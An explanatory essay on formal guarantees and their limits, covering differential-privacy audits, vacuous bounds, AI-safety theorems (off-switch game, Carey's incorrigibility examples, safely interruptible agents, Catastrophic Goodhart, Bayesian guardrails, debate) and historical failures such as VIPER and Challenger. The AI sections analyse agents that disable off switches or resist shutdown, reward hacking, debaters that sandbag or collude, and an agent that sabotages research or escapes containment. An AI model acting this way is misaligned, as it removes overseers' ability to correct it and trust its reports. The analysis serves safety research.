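The usual way to train a private model limits how much each record can affect it. At each step, the program computes a change to the model's weights from each record in a batch. It shrinks any change that exceeds a set length, adds the changes together, and then adds noise in proportion to the most that one record could have contributed, which researchers call the sensitivity.

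In 2022, a variant of differentially private training called Backpropagation Clipping was claimed to recognize handwritten digits with 98.9 percent accuracy at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with ε 30 times smaller than in the previous best result. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, checked the claim by attacking the published code. They took an image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and drew a checkerboard in one corner. Then they trained 100,000 models on the standard data and another 100,000 on the same data plus this image. They guessed that a model had seen the image if its error in predicting the wrong label was below a threshold they had chosen using other models.

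Tramèr and colleagues guessed that the image was in the training data for 4,922 of the models that had been trained on it and 174 of those that had not, a ratio of 28. If ε were 0.21, as claimed, the ratio should be at most about 1.23. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with a probability of error below one in ten billion.

The cause was a bug in the code, which divided the sensitivity by the batch size even though the clipping step had already accounted for it. With batches of 4,096 images, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The audit therefore refuted the guarantee for the program but not the theorem. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. With the right amount, the model is much less accurate, so the reported combination of accuracy and privacy had depended on the bug.

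Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, which take about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99 percent confidence. As with other tests, an audit that finds no leak is much weaker evidence, because testing another record might have revealed one.

### Privacy auditing since 2022

Training even 1,000 copies of a large language model for an audit is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) presents a method that needs only one. The auditor randomly includes or leaves out each of many test records, trains the model, and then guesses which records were in the training data. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports attacks that come close to measuring the full leakage on standard benchmarks. When the measured leakage is almost as high as the proved limit, the limit is roughly correct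 and not needlessly pessimistic.

Cebere and colleagues look inside the program instead. Their tool runs it on one dataset and saves the output of every step that adds noise. It then changes one record and runs the program again, but replays the saved outputs. If code that should not depend on the data now behaves differently, the data has leaked into it. The tool also measures how much the inputs to each noise step have changed and compares this with the sensitivity declared in the code. This check is aimed at mistakes like the one in Backpropagation Clipping. In 12 open-source libraries, they found 13 violations that affect the claimed guarantees.

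Sometimes the mathematics behind a bound is wrong. *SnapAudit* (2025) audits systems that put private examples in a language model's prompt. It measured an ε of 17.34 where the stated value was 16, because developers had used a standard noise formula that is inadequate for such large values of ε.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, argue that many published guarantees cover a different algorithm from the one that runs. The proofs are about a noisy total, but the programs usually divide this total by the batch size, or by the average batch size, which depends on the number of records. Dividing by a fixed number would be harmless, but if adding a record changes the divisor, it also slightly changes the spread of the noise, which an attacker can measure by seeing enough noisy values. All four implementations that Wang and colleagues audited leaked more than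 the usual proof allows.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the audits used small datasets. Adding a record to *N* others changes the average batch size by about one part in *N*, and detecting such a small change in the spread of noisy values takes roughly *N*²/2 of them. For 1,000 records that is half a million values, which is less than the number of weights in most networks, but for a million records it is half a trillion. However, Wang and colleagues argue that recent versions of Opacus, Meta's privacy library, can leak more than claimed even on large datasets, because they round the average batch size down to a whole number.

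### Bounds that exclude nothing

For most purposes, ε = 8 is close to vacuous. Other bounds are completely vacuous, including some from learning theory, which aims to predict how well a model will do on new data. One classic theorem covers any model chosen from a finite list of *H* possibilities. If the developers train it on *n* independent examples, then with 95 percent confidence

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((ln *H* + 3)/(2*n*))

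A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln *H* is about 22 million. With 60,000 training images, the added term is about 13.6, or 1,360 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100 percent, the theorem gives no useful limit on how often the network will be wrong on new images. The developers would need more than a billion training images to reduce the added term to 10 percentage points.

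The bound is so loose because it has to cover every network that training might have produced. If the developers set aside 10,000 images and test the finished network on them, the list contains only one network, so ln *H* is zero and the added term is about 1.2 percentage points. Tighter theorems give useful figures for some networks without a separate test, but the test is usually the better way to find out an error rate.

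A bound can also be too weak for a heavily used system. A service that answers a billion requests a day could cause 10,000 harmful results daily and still meet a bound of 10⁻⁵ on the chance of harm per request.

### When conditions change or someone attacks

Most bounds derived from data assume that future cases will resemble past ones. Conformal prediction, for example, relies heavily on this assumption. It works with any classifier and outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with, say, 90 percent probability, provided the assumption holds.

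Suppose the robot's classifier has to tell people from pallets and forklifts. The engineers take 99 labeled images not used in training and give each a score, which is higher when the classifier finds the right label less plausible. They then find the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the program outputs the set of labels whose scores are no higher than that. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right label is equally likely to fall in any position in the ranking of all 100 scores, so the set contains the right label with a probability of at least 90 percent. The proof holds for any classifier, but a bad one produces larger sets.

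The 90 percent is an average. If nine images in ten come from the day shift, the right label might be in the set 94 percent of the time by day and only 54 percent at night (0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90). If the company moves its robots to the night shift, the figure falls to 54 percent. The theorem no longer applies, because the new images do not come from the same source as the old ones. If the engineers notice the change, they could repeat the procedure with images taken at night.

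An attacker can cause the same failure by approaching the robots only at night. The 3/*n* rule has this weakness too. Even after three million clean trials, an attacker who finds the one input in ten million that causes a failure can use it every time.

The probabilities in differential privacy, and in randomized smoothing for a given image, do not depend on the attacker's behavior in this way. They come from noise that the program generates itself, so an attacker who cannot predict or control the noise cannot change them.

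The two-channel bound loses most of its value under attack. It multiplies *p*B by the rate at which A fails in ordinary use, but an attacker will look for a situation in which A always fails. *p*A is then 1, and the bound in Littlewood and Rushby's example rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻². Only stronger evidence that B is perfect can lower it.

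## Theorems about ideal agents and the AI systems actually trained

The bound on a two-channel system fails against an attacker who looks for the worst case, and an AI system might itself be that attacker if it could do better by getting around its backup. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that a certain kind of agent would have no reason to do so. Their theorems are about agents defined by a few equations, such as one that always picks the action with the highest expected value. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing in those equations. A theorem applies to a trained model only if someone shows that the model is close enough to the kind of agent the theorem describes.

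### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid shutdown, even without a built-in instinct for self-preservation, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for an agent without this incentive.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The robot wants what is best for the human but does not know *U*, which may be negative. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

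If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of E[*U*], the average value of acting, and 0. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it otherwise, so the result is max(*U*, 0). This is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so its average is never less than the average of either:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The robot therefore never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

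Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human stops every harmful action, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision worse, since a human who reaches for the switch is telling the robot that the action is bad. A power cut caused by lightning would give the robot no information about the action, so a robot that expected only random shutdowns would gain nothing by waiting for them.

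People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

The value of waiting falls below 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4, so the robot does better to disable the switch. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it defers only if the human's error rate is below 5 percent. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that becomes more confident about what people want therefore tolerates less human error before it disables the switch.

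A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot's decision depends on how confident it is about what people want, and it makes the same decision when that confidence is mistaken. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot do much for them.

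The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, because those in the original paper are typically unrealistic. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

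A person's actions may also tell the robot less than it needs to know. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what the robot can infer when the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another. Suppose a person who wants to load a truck must walk to the dock, while one who wants a break can take it equally well at the dock or the canteen and is equally likely to walk to either. If the robot initially considers the two goals equally likely and then sees the person walk to the dock, it can be only two-thirds sure that they want to load the truck, however rational they are.

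To apply the theorem to a language model, someone would have to show that the model chooses actions by their expected value to people, that it is uncertain enough about that value, and that it treats an attempt to stop it as evidence about that value. A model that accepts shutdown in every test might do so for another reason, perhaps because training rewarded obedience. In that case, the theorem gives no grounds for expecting the model to accept shutdown in situations the tests didn't cover.

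### Robots with the wrong beliefs

The robot's beliefs about *U* also have to be correct. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the action is harmful, but the robot is certain that it is worth +10. The robot calculates that acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 − 10*e*, so it will act at once if there is any chance of human error. Evidence cannot change its belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies the robot's prior probability of harm, which is zero, by a factor that depends on the evidence.

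*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through several failures of this kind. Carey uses a sign error in the robot's reward function and notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problems. In his game, a safe action is always worth 1 to the human, while a risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. One robot in ten has the sign error and values the −50 outcome at +54. It takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and continues even if she tells it to shut down on the way. The error coincides with the bad outcome 5 percent of the time, which reduces her average payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so she would be better off without the robot.

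If the developers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. She then gets 1 from a correct robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But this works only if the faulty robot has to pass a point where she can press the shutdown button, because it will take any route that avoids one.

Carey then considered rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a correct robot shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward equals what the robot expects to gain by carrying on, the robot has no strong preference, and trivial differences decide what it does. For example, the faulty robot lets the human stop it if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if it could gain slightly by using the button's parts for something else.

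Another safeguard is to make the robot obey for a trial period and let it take over only if its model has predicted the human's choices accurately. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, and the robot's predictions are perfect because its model doesn't distinguish the two. After the trial, the robot always takes the bad one. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely, even though its predictions were perfect.

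This does not contradict the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes correct beliefs. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, which can include the system's beliefs. He would prefer a small, simple shutdown module, much like the warehouse robot's braking program, that engineers can verify separately and that works despite large errors elsewhere. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, which a proof about the module's code cannot establish.

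### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can acquire a reason to avoid interruptions even if it starts without one. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

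Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an action that the operator forces on the robot, and compare two standard algorithms. Both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the long-run reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target:

Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

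Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the highest-valued action the robot could take next, even if the operator forces a worse one. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, so each forced return lowers its estimate of the value of working outdoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a Q-learning agent ends up behaving as if nobody will interrupt it again, whereas Sarsa may learn to avoid interruptions. They also show how to fix Sarsa by having it learn from an action it would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

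The proofs about these two algorithms assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. To allow this much exploration, the button must sometimes fail, which is undesirable in an emergency stop, though the failures become rarer over time. The operator's reward function must also be correct, so the theorem does not help with Carey's sign error.

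Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly without needing to estimate the value of each action. When developers apply reinforcement learning to language models, they usually use a method of this type. Before that stage, a language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about AI systems and off switches, so it might resist shutdown for reasons it did not learn from being interrupted.

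### Rewards with extreme errors

The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect people's ratings of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The scores contain errors, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, in the hope of staying where the scores are accurate. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence,

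*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the new model gives answer *x* and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the original did.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty is enough to prevent bad results. In the paper, the score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true quality of an answer and *X* is the error. Whether the penalty is enough depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

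Suppose an answer from the original model has a 1 in *t*³ chance of an error greater than *t*. Such errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not astronomically so. If a new model gave answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred, its average score would rise by more than 10 without its answers getting any better, and the KL divergence would be only about 0.15. If it instead gave answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000, the gain would be at least as large and the divergence would fall to about 0.0003. With larger and rarer errors, a model can raise its average score by any amount for almost no penalty.

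Suppose the chance of an error greater than *t* is e^(−*t*), which makes the errors light-tailed. The same gain of 10 then requires a divergence of about 10 in both cases, so the penalty works. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit, then reducing the penalty improves the answers without limit.

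Researchers can investigate these conditions. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. They also searched for unusually high-scoring strings of text. A model that produced the best string they found 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average score, at a divergence of more than 13. This is mildly reassuring about those two reward models, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the search may have missed much higher scores.

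The other condition, independence, seems not to hold in practice. In earlier RLHF experiments, answers got worse when training pushed the score too far, which should not happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

The alarming half of the result shows only that a model with a high score and useless answers exists. It doesn't show that training will find one, and Kwa and colleagues think the usual objective more often produces other models. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, but this has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

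### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers how to build a guardrail under uncertainty about how the world works. The guardrail would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high, which would make it a verifier in the sense of Guaranteed Safe AI. The paper compares the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. Taking a vote could be disastrous if the correct member is in the minority. Following whoever predicts the most harm would be safe, but that member's theory may be far-fetched.

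Their compromise weighs each theory by its posterior, the probability it has once the data are in. The guardrail picks the theory τ that maximizes

P(τ given the data) × P(harm given the action and τ)

and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. The proof is short. The true theory generated the data, so with enough independent observations its posterior is higher than any other. If a different theory still has the larger product, it must make up for its lower posterior by predicting more harm than the true theory does. The bound is then at least as high as the true probability.

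Suppose the guardrail is considering three theories about an action:

| Posterior | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.0009 |
| 9 percent | 50 percent | 0.045 |
| 1 percent | 100 percent | 0.01 |

It picks the second theory and reports a bound of 50 percent, although the average over all three is about 5.6 percent. A guardrail this cautious would block many harmless actions. Yet if the third theory is true, 50 percent is still too low. This does not contradict the theorem, because the data are not yet sufficient to identify the true theory. The theorem establishes that some number of independent observations is enough, but does not give that number. Bengio and colleagues also have a version for dependent observations, but its bounds hold only with a certain probability, which is generally lower for tighter bounds.

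The true theory must be among the candidates and have a prior above zero, as in the off-switch game. If it is missing, the posterior can still concentrate on the candidates closest to it, which may predict ordinary data well but be badly wrong about a rare disaster. The guardrail also needs data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work, and an agent might learn to cause harm that the data do not record. Nobody can calculate these posteriors exactly for a realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and its errors would need a bound too.

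### Debate

All of these results require someone to know, or to learn, whether an action was good. That is difficult when an AI system does work that people cannot evaluate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate the answer to a question and rewarding the one a human judge picks as the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw.

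Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and the judge has time to check only one. The critic says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds a single step is left. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarizes how far this can go in theory. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, play optimally and can cross-examine each other, a judge who can do only modest checking can get the right answer to any question in NEXP, a huge class that includes some questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

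Real debaters have limited computing power, so they may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. An ordinary computer can quickly test whether a large number is prime, but there is no known fast way for it to find the factors of one that isn't. A dishonest debater can claim that a composite number is prime, divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but neither debater can say which. In the original game, the honest debater has to pick a range, probably picks one without a factor, and fails to refute the argument.

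In the 2025 protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks the argument into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the flaw. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9 percent chance of containing no factor. The prover cannot show that any of these probabilities is wrong, because it cannot locate the factor either. But across 1,000 claims, these probabilities imply that about one is false, so the argument as a whole proves nothing. The protocol therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not greatly affect the final answer. When this condition fails, the protocol remains safe but is not much use, because it gives no answer.

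Buhl and colleagues, who are mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what else a developer would need in order to rely on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by inventing results. The argument that it will not do so has several premises:

| Premise | What would support it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best play | Evidence that neither is avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward | Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get robust evidence of this |
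| The best play is honest in nearly all cases | A theorem about the protocol, plus stability | Many useful questions may be unstable |
| Judges reward correct answers | Tests of human judgment on the questions that reach them | People may share a bias, so the sketch excludes questions of value |
| The system stays honest in use | Continued training on new questions | It can drift between one update and the next |
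| A few dishonest answers cannot do serious harm | An offline data centre that developers regularly reset | The data centre must be secure, and the agent not extremely superhuman |

The premise about best play is the hardest to satisfy, because a model could deliberately avoid a winning argument so that training doesn't reinforce it. The last premise matters because the rest of the argument limits only how often the agent is dishonest. At an error rate of 1 percent, an agent that answers 10,000 questions gives about 100 bad answers. A company can accept that if each bad answer wastes a day's work, but not if one of them approves a dangerous model. The data centre must also keep the agent from getting out, which the test environment in the Hugging Face breach failed to do.

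Experiments offer some support, since debate helps judges reach the right answer when the debaters have information that the judges lack. So far the improvement has not carried over to cases where debaters and judges have much the same information. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case from their sketch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more generally that alignment safety cases justify a finished system when they should guide safety work throughout the system's life.

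Another theorem about ideal agents shows how debate might go wrong. Levine describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, which shows that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Here S is "both FairBots cooperate". Levine points out that programs this transparent to each other could also collude against the people they work for. Two debaters with goals beyond winning might do so, although today's neural networks cannot prove anything comparable about each other's weights.

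### Are these theorems worth proving?

Critics object that such results only move the difficult part into an assumption. To know that the off-switch robot will defer, people first have to know that it has the right beliefs about what they want, and giving an AI system those beliefs was the original problem. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection to world models.

How much a theorem about ideal agents tells us about a trained system depends on whether the quantities in the theorem can be measured in that system. Kwa and colleagues turned a vague worry about RLHF into a question about the distribution of a reward model's errors, and got a partial answer with about 13 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. Critics who say such theorems don't apply to trained systems are wrong about this one. They are largely right about the off-switch game as applied to language models, because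 nobody can read a prior over human preferences from a network's weights. Debate is an intermediate case. Buhl and colleagues argue that it is easier to show that a model is not passing up rewards than to define and detect a scheming model. They suggest, among other things, freezing one debater and training the other against it. If the frozen debater still earns about as much, it was probably not holding back its best arguments.

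Theorems also rule out designs before anyone builds them. The off-switch game shows why an agent that is certain of its goal and doubts the human's judgment would resist shutdown even if no one programmed it to. Carey's examples show that neither a large reward for shutting down nor an exactly balanced one makes shutdown reliable. These negative results depend less on a close match with real systems, since a scheme that fails in a simple game is doubtful in a complicated one.

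Some defenders argue that theorems are the only evidence that will still hold when systems become much more capable, because tests cover only existing systems. That is true only if the theorems' assumptions also still hold. The debate sketch, for example, assumes an agent that is only slightly superhuman.

Others reply that an assumption does not have to be exactly true, which is right when small errors have small effects, as they usually do in bridges. In Carey's game, however, one wrong sign turns a helpful robot into one that causes the human a loss of 50. A theorem about an approximately ideal agent would need to show how much worse the agent's behavior can get as the approximation gets worse. The off-switch theorem does not do this for errors in the robot's beliefs.

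Outsiders cannot easily tell how much any of this has changed the training of deployed models. Developers were already using a KL penalty in RLHF before Kwa and colleagues proved results about its limits. The Bayesian guardrail and the debate safety case still needed major research when they were proposed. Levine wrote in September 2026 that current safety practice relies on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning, and that newer models can increasingly reason without one. But companies do not publish everything about their training, and a theorem can influence engineers who never cite it.

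Many researchers would rather build systems, see how they fail and correct them. Levine makes room for both approaches by dividing the work into stages: defining the desired behavior, measuring it, training for it, testing and deploying. When a system fails in use, people return to an earlier stage. But this cycle works only if people can stop and change a system that has gone wrong. An agent that resists correction prevents them from learning from that failure, so shutdown is one of the hardest properties to get right by trial and error alone.

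## Formal results that changed practice, and those that did not

Fields older than AI have better records of whether and how formal results changed practice. For half a century, people have proved or calculated things about processors, reactors, trains and loans, and investigators have often found out what others did with the results. For each case, we can ask what someone proved or calculated, what people claimed for it, what anyone did differently because of it, and what happened.

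### A processor sold as proved

In the 1980s, the British Ministry of Defence feared that computer errors had already killed people and would kill more. Its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses such as aircraft and reactor control. VIPER was simple and stopped on any illegal instruction or arithmetic overflow. In 1987, two of its designers wrote that they had used formal methods "to prove that the gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification". The next year, VIPER was advertised as the first commercial microprocessor to come with such a proof.

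NASA hired two verification experts from Texas to examine the claim. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, explain that the designers had described the chip at four levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the individual logic gates. The claim needed a chain of proofs from the top level to the bottom, and the chain had gaps:

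| Link | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the phases of each instruction | Proof by hand | Invalid, because the description of the phases contained errors |
| The same link, with the errors corrected | Machine-checked proof | Finished, but no other link used it |
| Instructions to blocks, such as the arithmetic unit | Machine-checked proof | Unfinished |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

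Avra Cohn of Cambridge University worked on the machine-checked proofs. She finished one, which took six months and more than a million elementary steps. She discovered, for example, that the description of the phases checked the previous instruction for illegality instead of the one the processor had just fetched. The chips did not have this fault, because the designers had written that description only for the proof. Cohn stopped work on the other proof partly because nobody had developed the necessary theorems about strings of bits. She sent the designers her partial results and warned that people should take great care before calling that level of the design "verified".

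Simulation could not fully check the arithmetic unit because the number of patterns needed to check an adder's carry output doubles with each extra bit, from about 64 for 4 bits to about 17 billion for 32. The designers therefore simulated the unit as eight slices of 4 bits each and argued informally that the slices would work together.

Even a complete chain would have left out much of what buyers cared about. The top-level specification omitted signed numbers, although the processor was supposed to stop when signed arithmetic overflowed, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a VIPER program adds two signed integers correctly. The specification also omitted resets and memory failures, which several of the chip's safety features were meant to handle.

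Brock and Hunt called the claims of formal verification "unfounded". John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded in the report's foreword that the proof was incomplete but remained confident in the design because of informal argument, simulation and tests of chips. Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991 for misrepresenting what it had proved. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what a seller may call a proof. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote about VIPER in *The fangs of the VIPER* in 1991.

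The formal work itself was useful. The simulations revealed errors in early gate designs that one designer said ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. The team later repeated the low-level checks with a better tool and sponsored a second, independent gate-level design. Buyers who believed the advertisement would have had less reason to ask for either.

### One core melt in 20,000 years

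In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. His team listed the events that could start an accident and the safety systems that would then have to fail, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied the probabilities along every path. This gave an estimate of about one core melt per 20,000 years of running a reactor. The executive summary compared the risk to the public with everyday and natural dangers, including meteorites. It put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year with 100 reactors running.

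As with a two-channel system, multiplying the failure probabilities gives too low a figure if one event can disable several safety systems. This had happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama a few months before the study came out, when a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that burned through the control cables of many safety systems.

The commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978, the group endorsed the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in their numbers. It could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, and it found that the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and declared the overall risk figure unreliable.

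Ten weeks later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The United States then had about 70 reactors, so Rasmussen's figure implied one core melt roughly every 290 years. One accident is not enough to refute that figure, but it suggests the figure was too low.

But Rasmussen's team had also calculated that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let water escape slowly, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The most useful result of WASH-1400 was its ranking of causes, which is less sensitive to errors in the individual probabilities than the total risk is. Regulators made little use of this ranking before the accident, but afterwards they began to apply the method to individual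 plants.

### The Space Shuttle's two failure rates

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in an appendix that NASA managers had officially put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

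The managers did not base their number on flight records. An official responsible for safety at the launch site had counted 121 failures in about 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 24. He allowed for the greater care that NASA takes with crewed flights, but still could not get the failure rate far below 1 in 100.

Feynman also examined a calculation about the rubber seals in the booster rockets, one of which failed on Challenger. Hot gas had eroded seals on earlier flights, in one case burning a third of the way through, and NASA inferred a "safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because it has already failed to behave as designed. NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, in which the damage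 grew with the 0.58 power of the heat. Engineers had picked 0.58 because it fitted the data, and observed erosion could still be twice or half the predicted amount.

These numbers allowed flights to continue and helped NASA present the Shuttle as safe enough for ordinary citizens, such as the schoolteacher who was among the seven who died. NASA lost a second Shuttle in 2003 and ended the programme after 135 flights. That is a loss rate of about 1 in 68, close to the engineers' guess. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million.

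### A formula its users did not believe

In the 2000s, banks pooled thousands of loans and sold the pools in slices. The safest slice lost money only if a large share of the loans defaulted, so its value depended on how likely the loans were to default together. Banks calculated this with the Gaussian copula, which David Li had adapted for credit in 2000.

The mathematics behind it is sound. A theorem of 1959 shows that analysts can always separate the risks of individual loans from a function, called a copula, that describes how they are linked. The theorem does not identify the right copula for a given pool. Banks chose the one based on the bell curve because it was convenient, and usually assumed the same correlation ρ between all pairs of loans. If each loan in a very large pool defaults with probability *p*, then

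P(more than a share *x* default) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − ρ) Φ⁻¹(*x*))/√ρ)

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations on the bell curve back into a probability. Suppose that each loan has a 5 percent chance of default and that a slice loses money if more than 20 percent of them default. With ρ = 0.1, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 270. With ρ = 0.3, it is about 1 in 23. An investor who bought the slice as nearly riskless was therefore relying on an estimate of ρ, and few records showed how home loans in different regions would behave in a national slump.

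Rating agencies used models from the same family. Standard & Poor's estimated that a top-rated slice of a pool had about a 0.12 percent chance of defaulting within five years. It later found that about 28 percent of these slices had defaulted. The copula accounted for only part of the error, because the agencies had also underestimated how often individual borrowers would default.

MacKenzie, the sociologist who had written about VIPER, interviewed the people who built and used these models, and published the findings with Taylor Spears in 2014. Many of the banks' own modelers knew the copula's faults well and had little respect for it, contrary to press suggestions that bankers had trusted a formula they did not understand. Their banks kept it for organizational reasons. Traders at different banks could negotiate in terms of ρ because everyone used the same model. Accountants accepted valuations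 based on a market standard, which let traders count the expected profit from a deal lasting several years on the day it was signed, and receive a bonus for it. A modeler with a better formula would have had to persuade the other banks, the accountants and the traders to switch. More mathematical scrutiny would not have solved this problem, because the people who could have acted on the criticism already knew it.

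### Probative blindness

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after mid-air refueling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. The assessors had classed a fire in that part of the aircraft as improbable.

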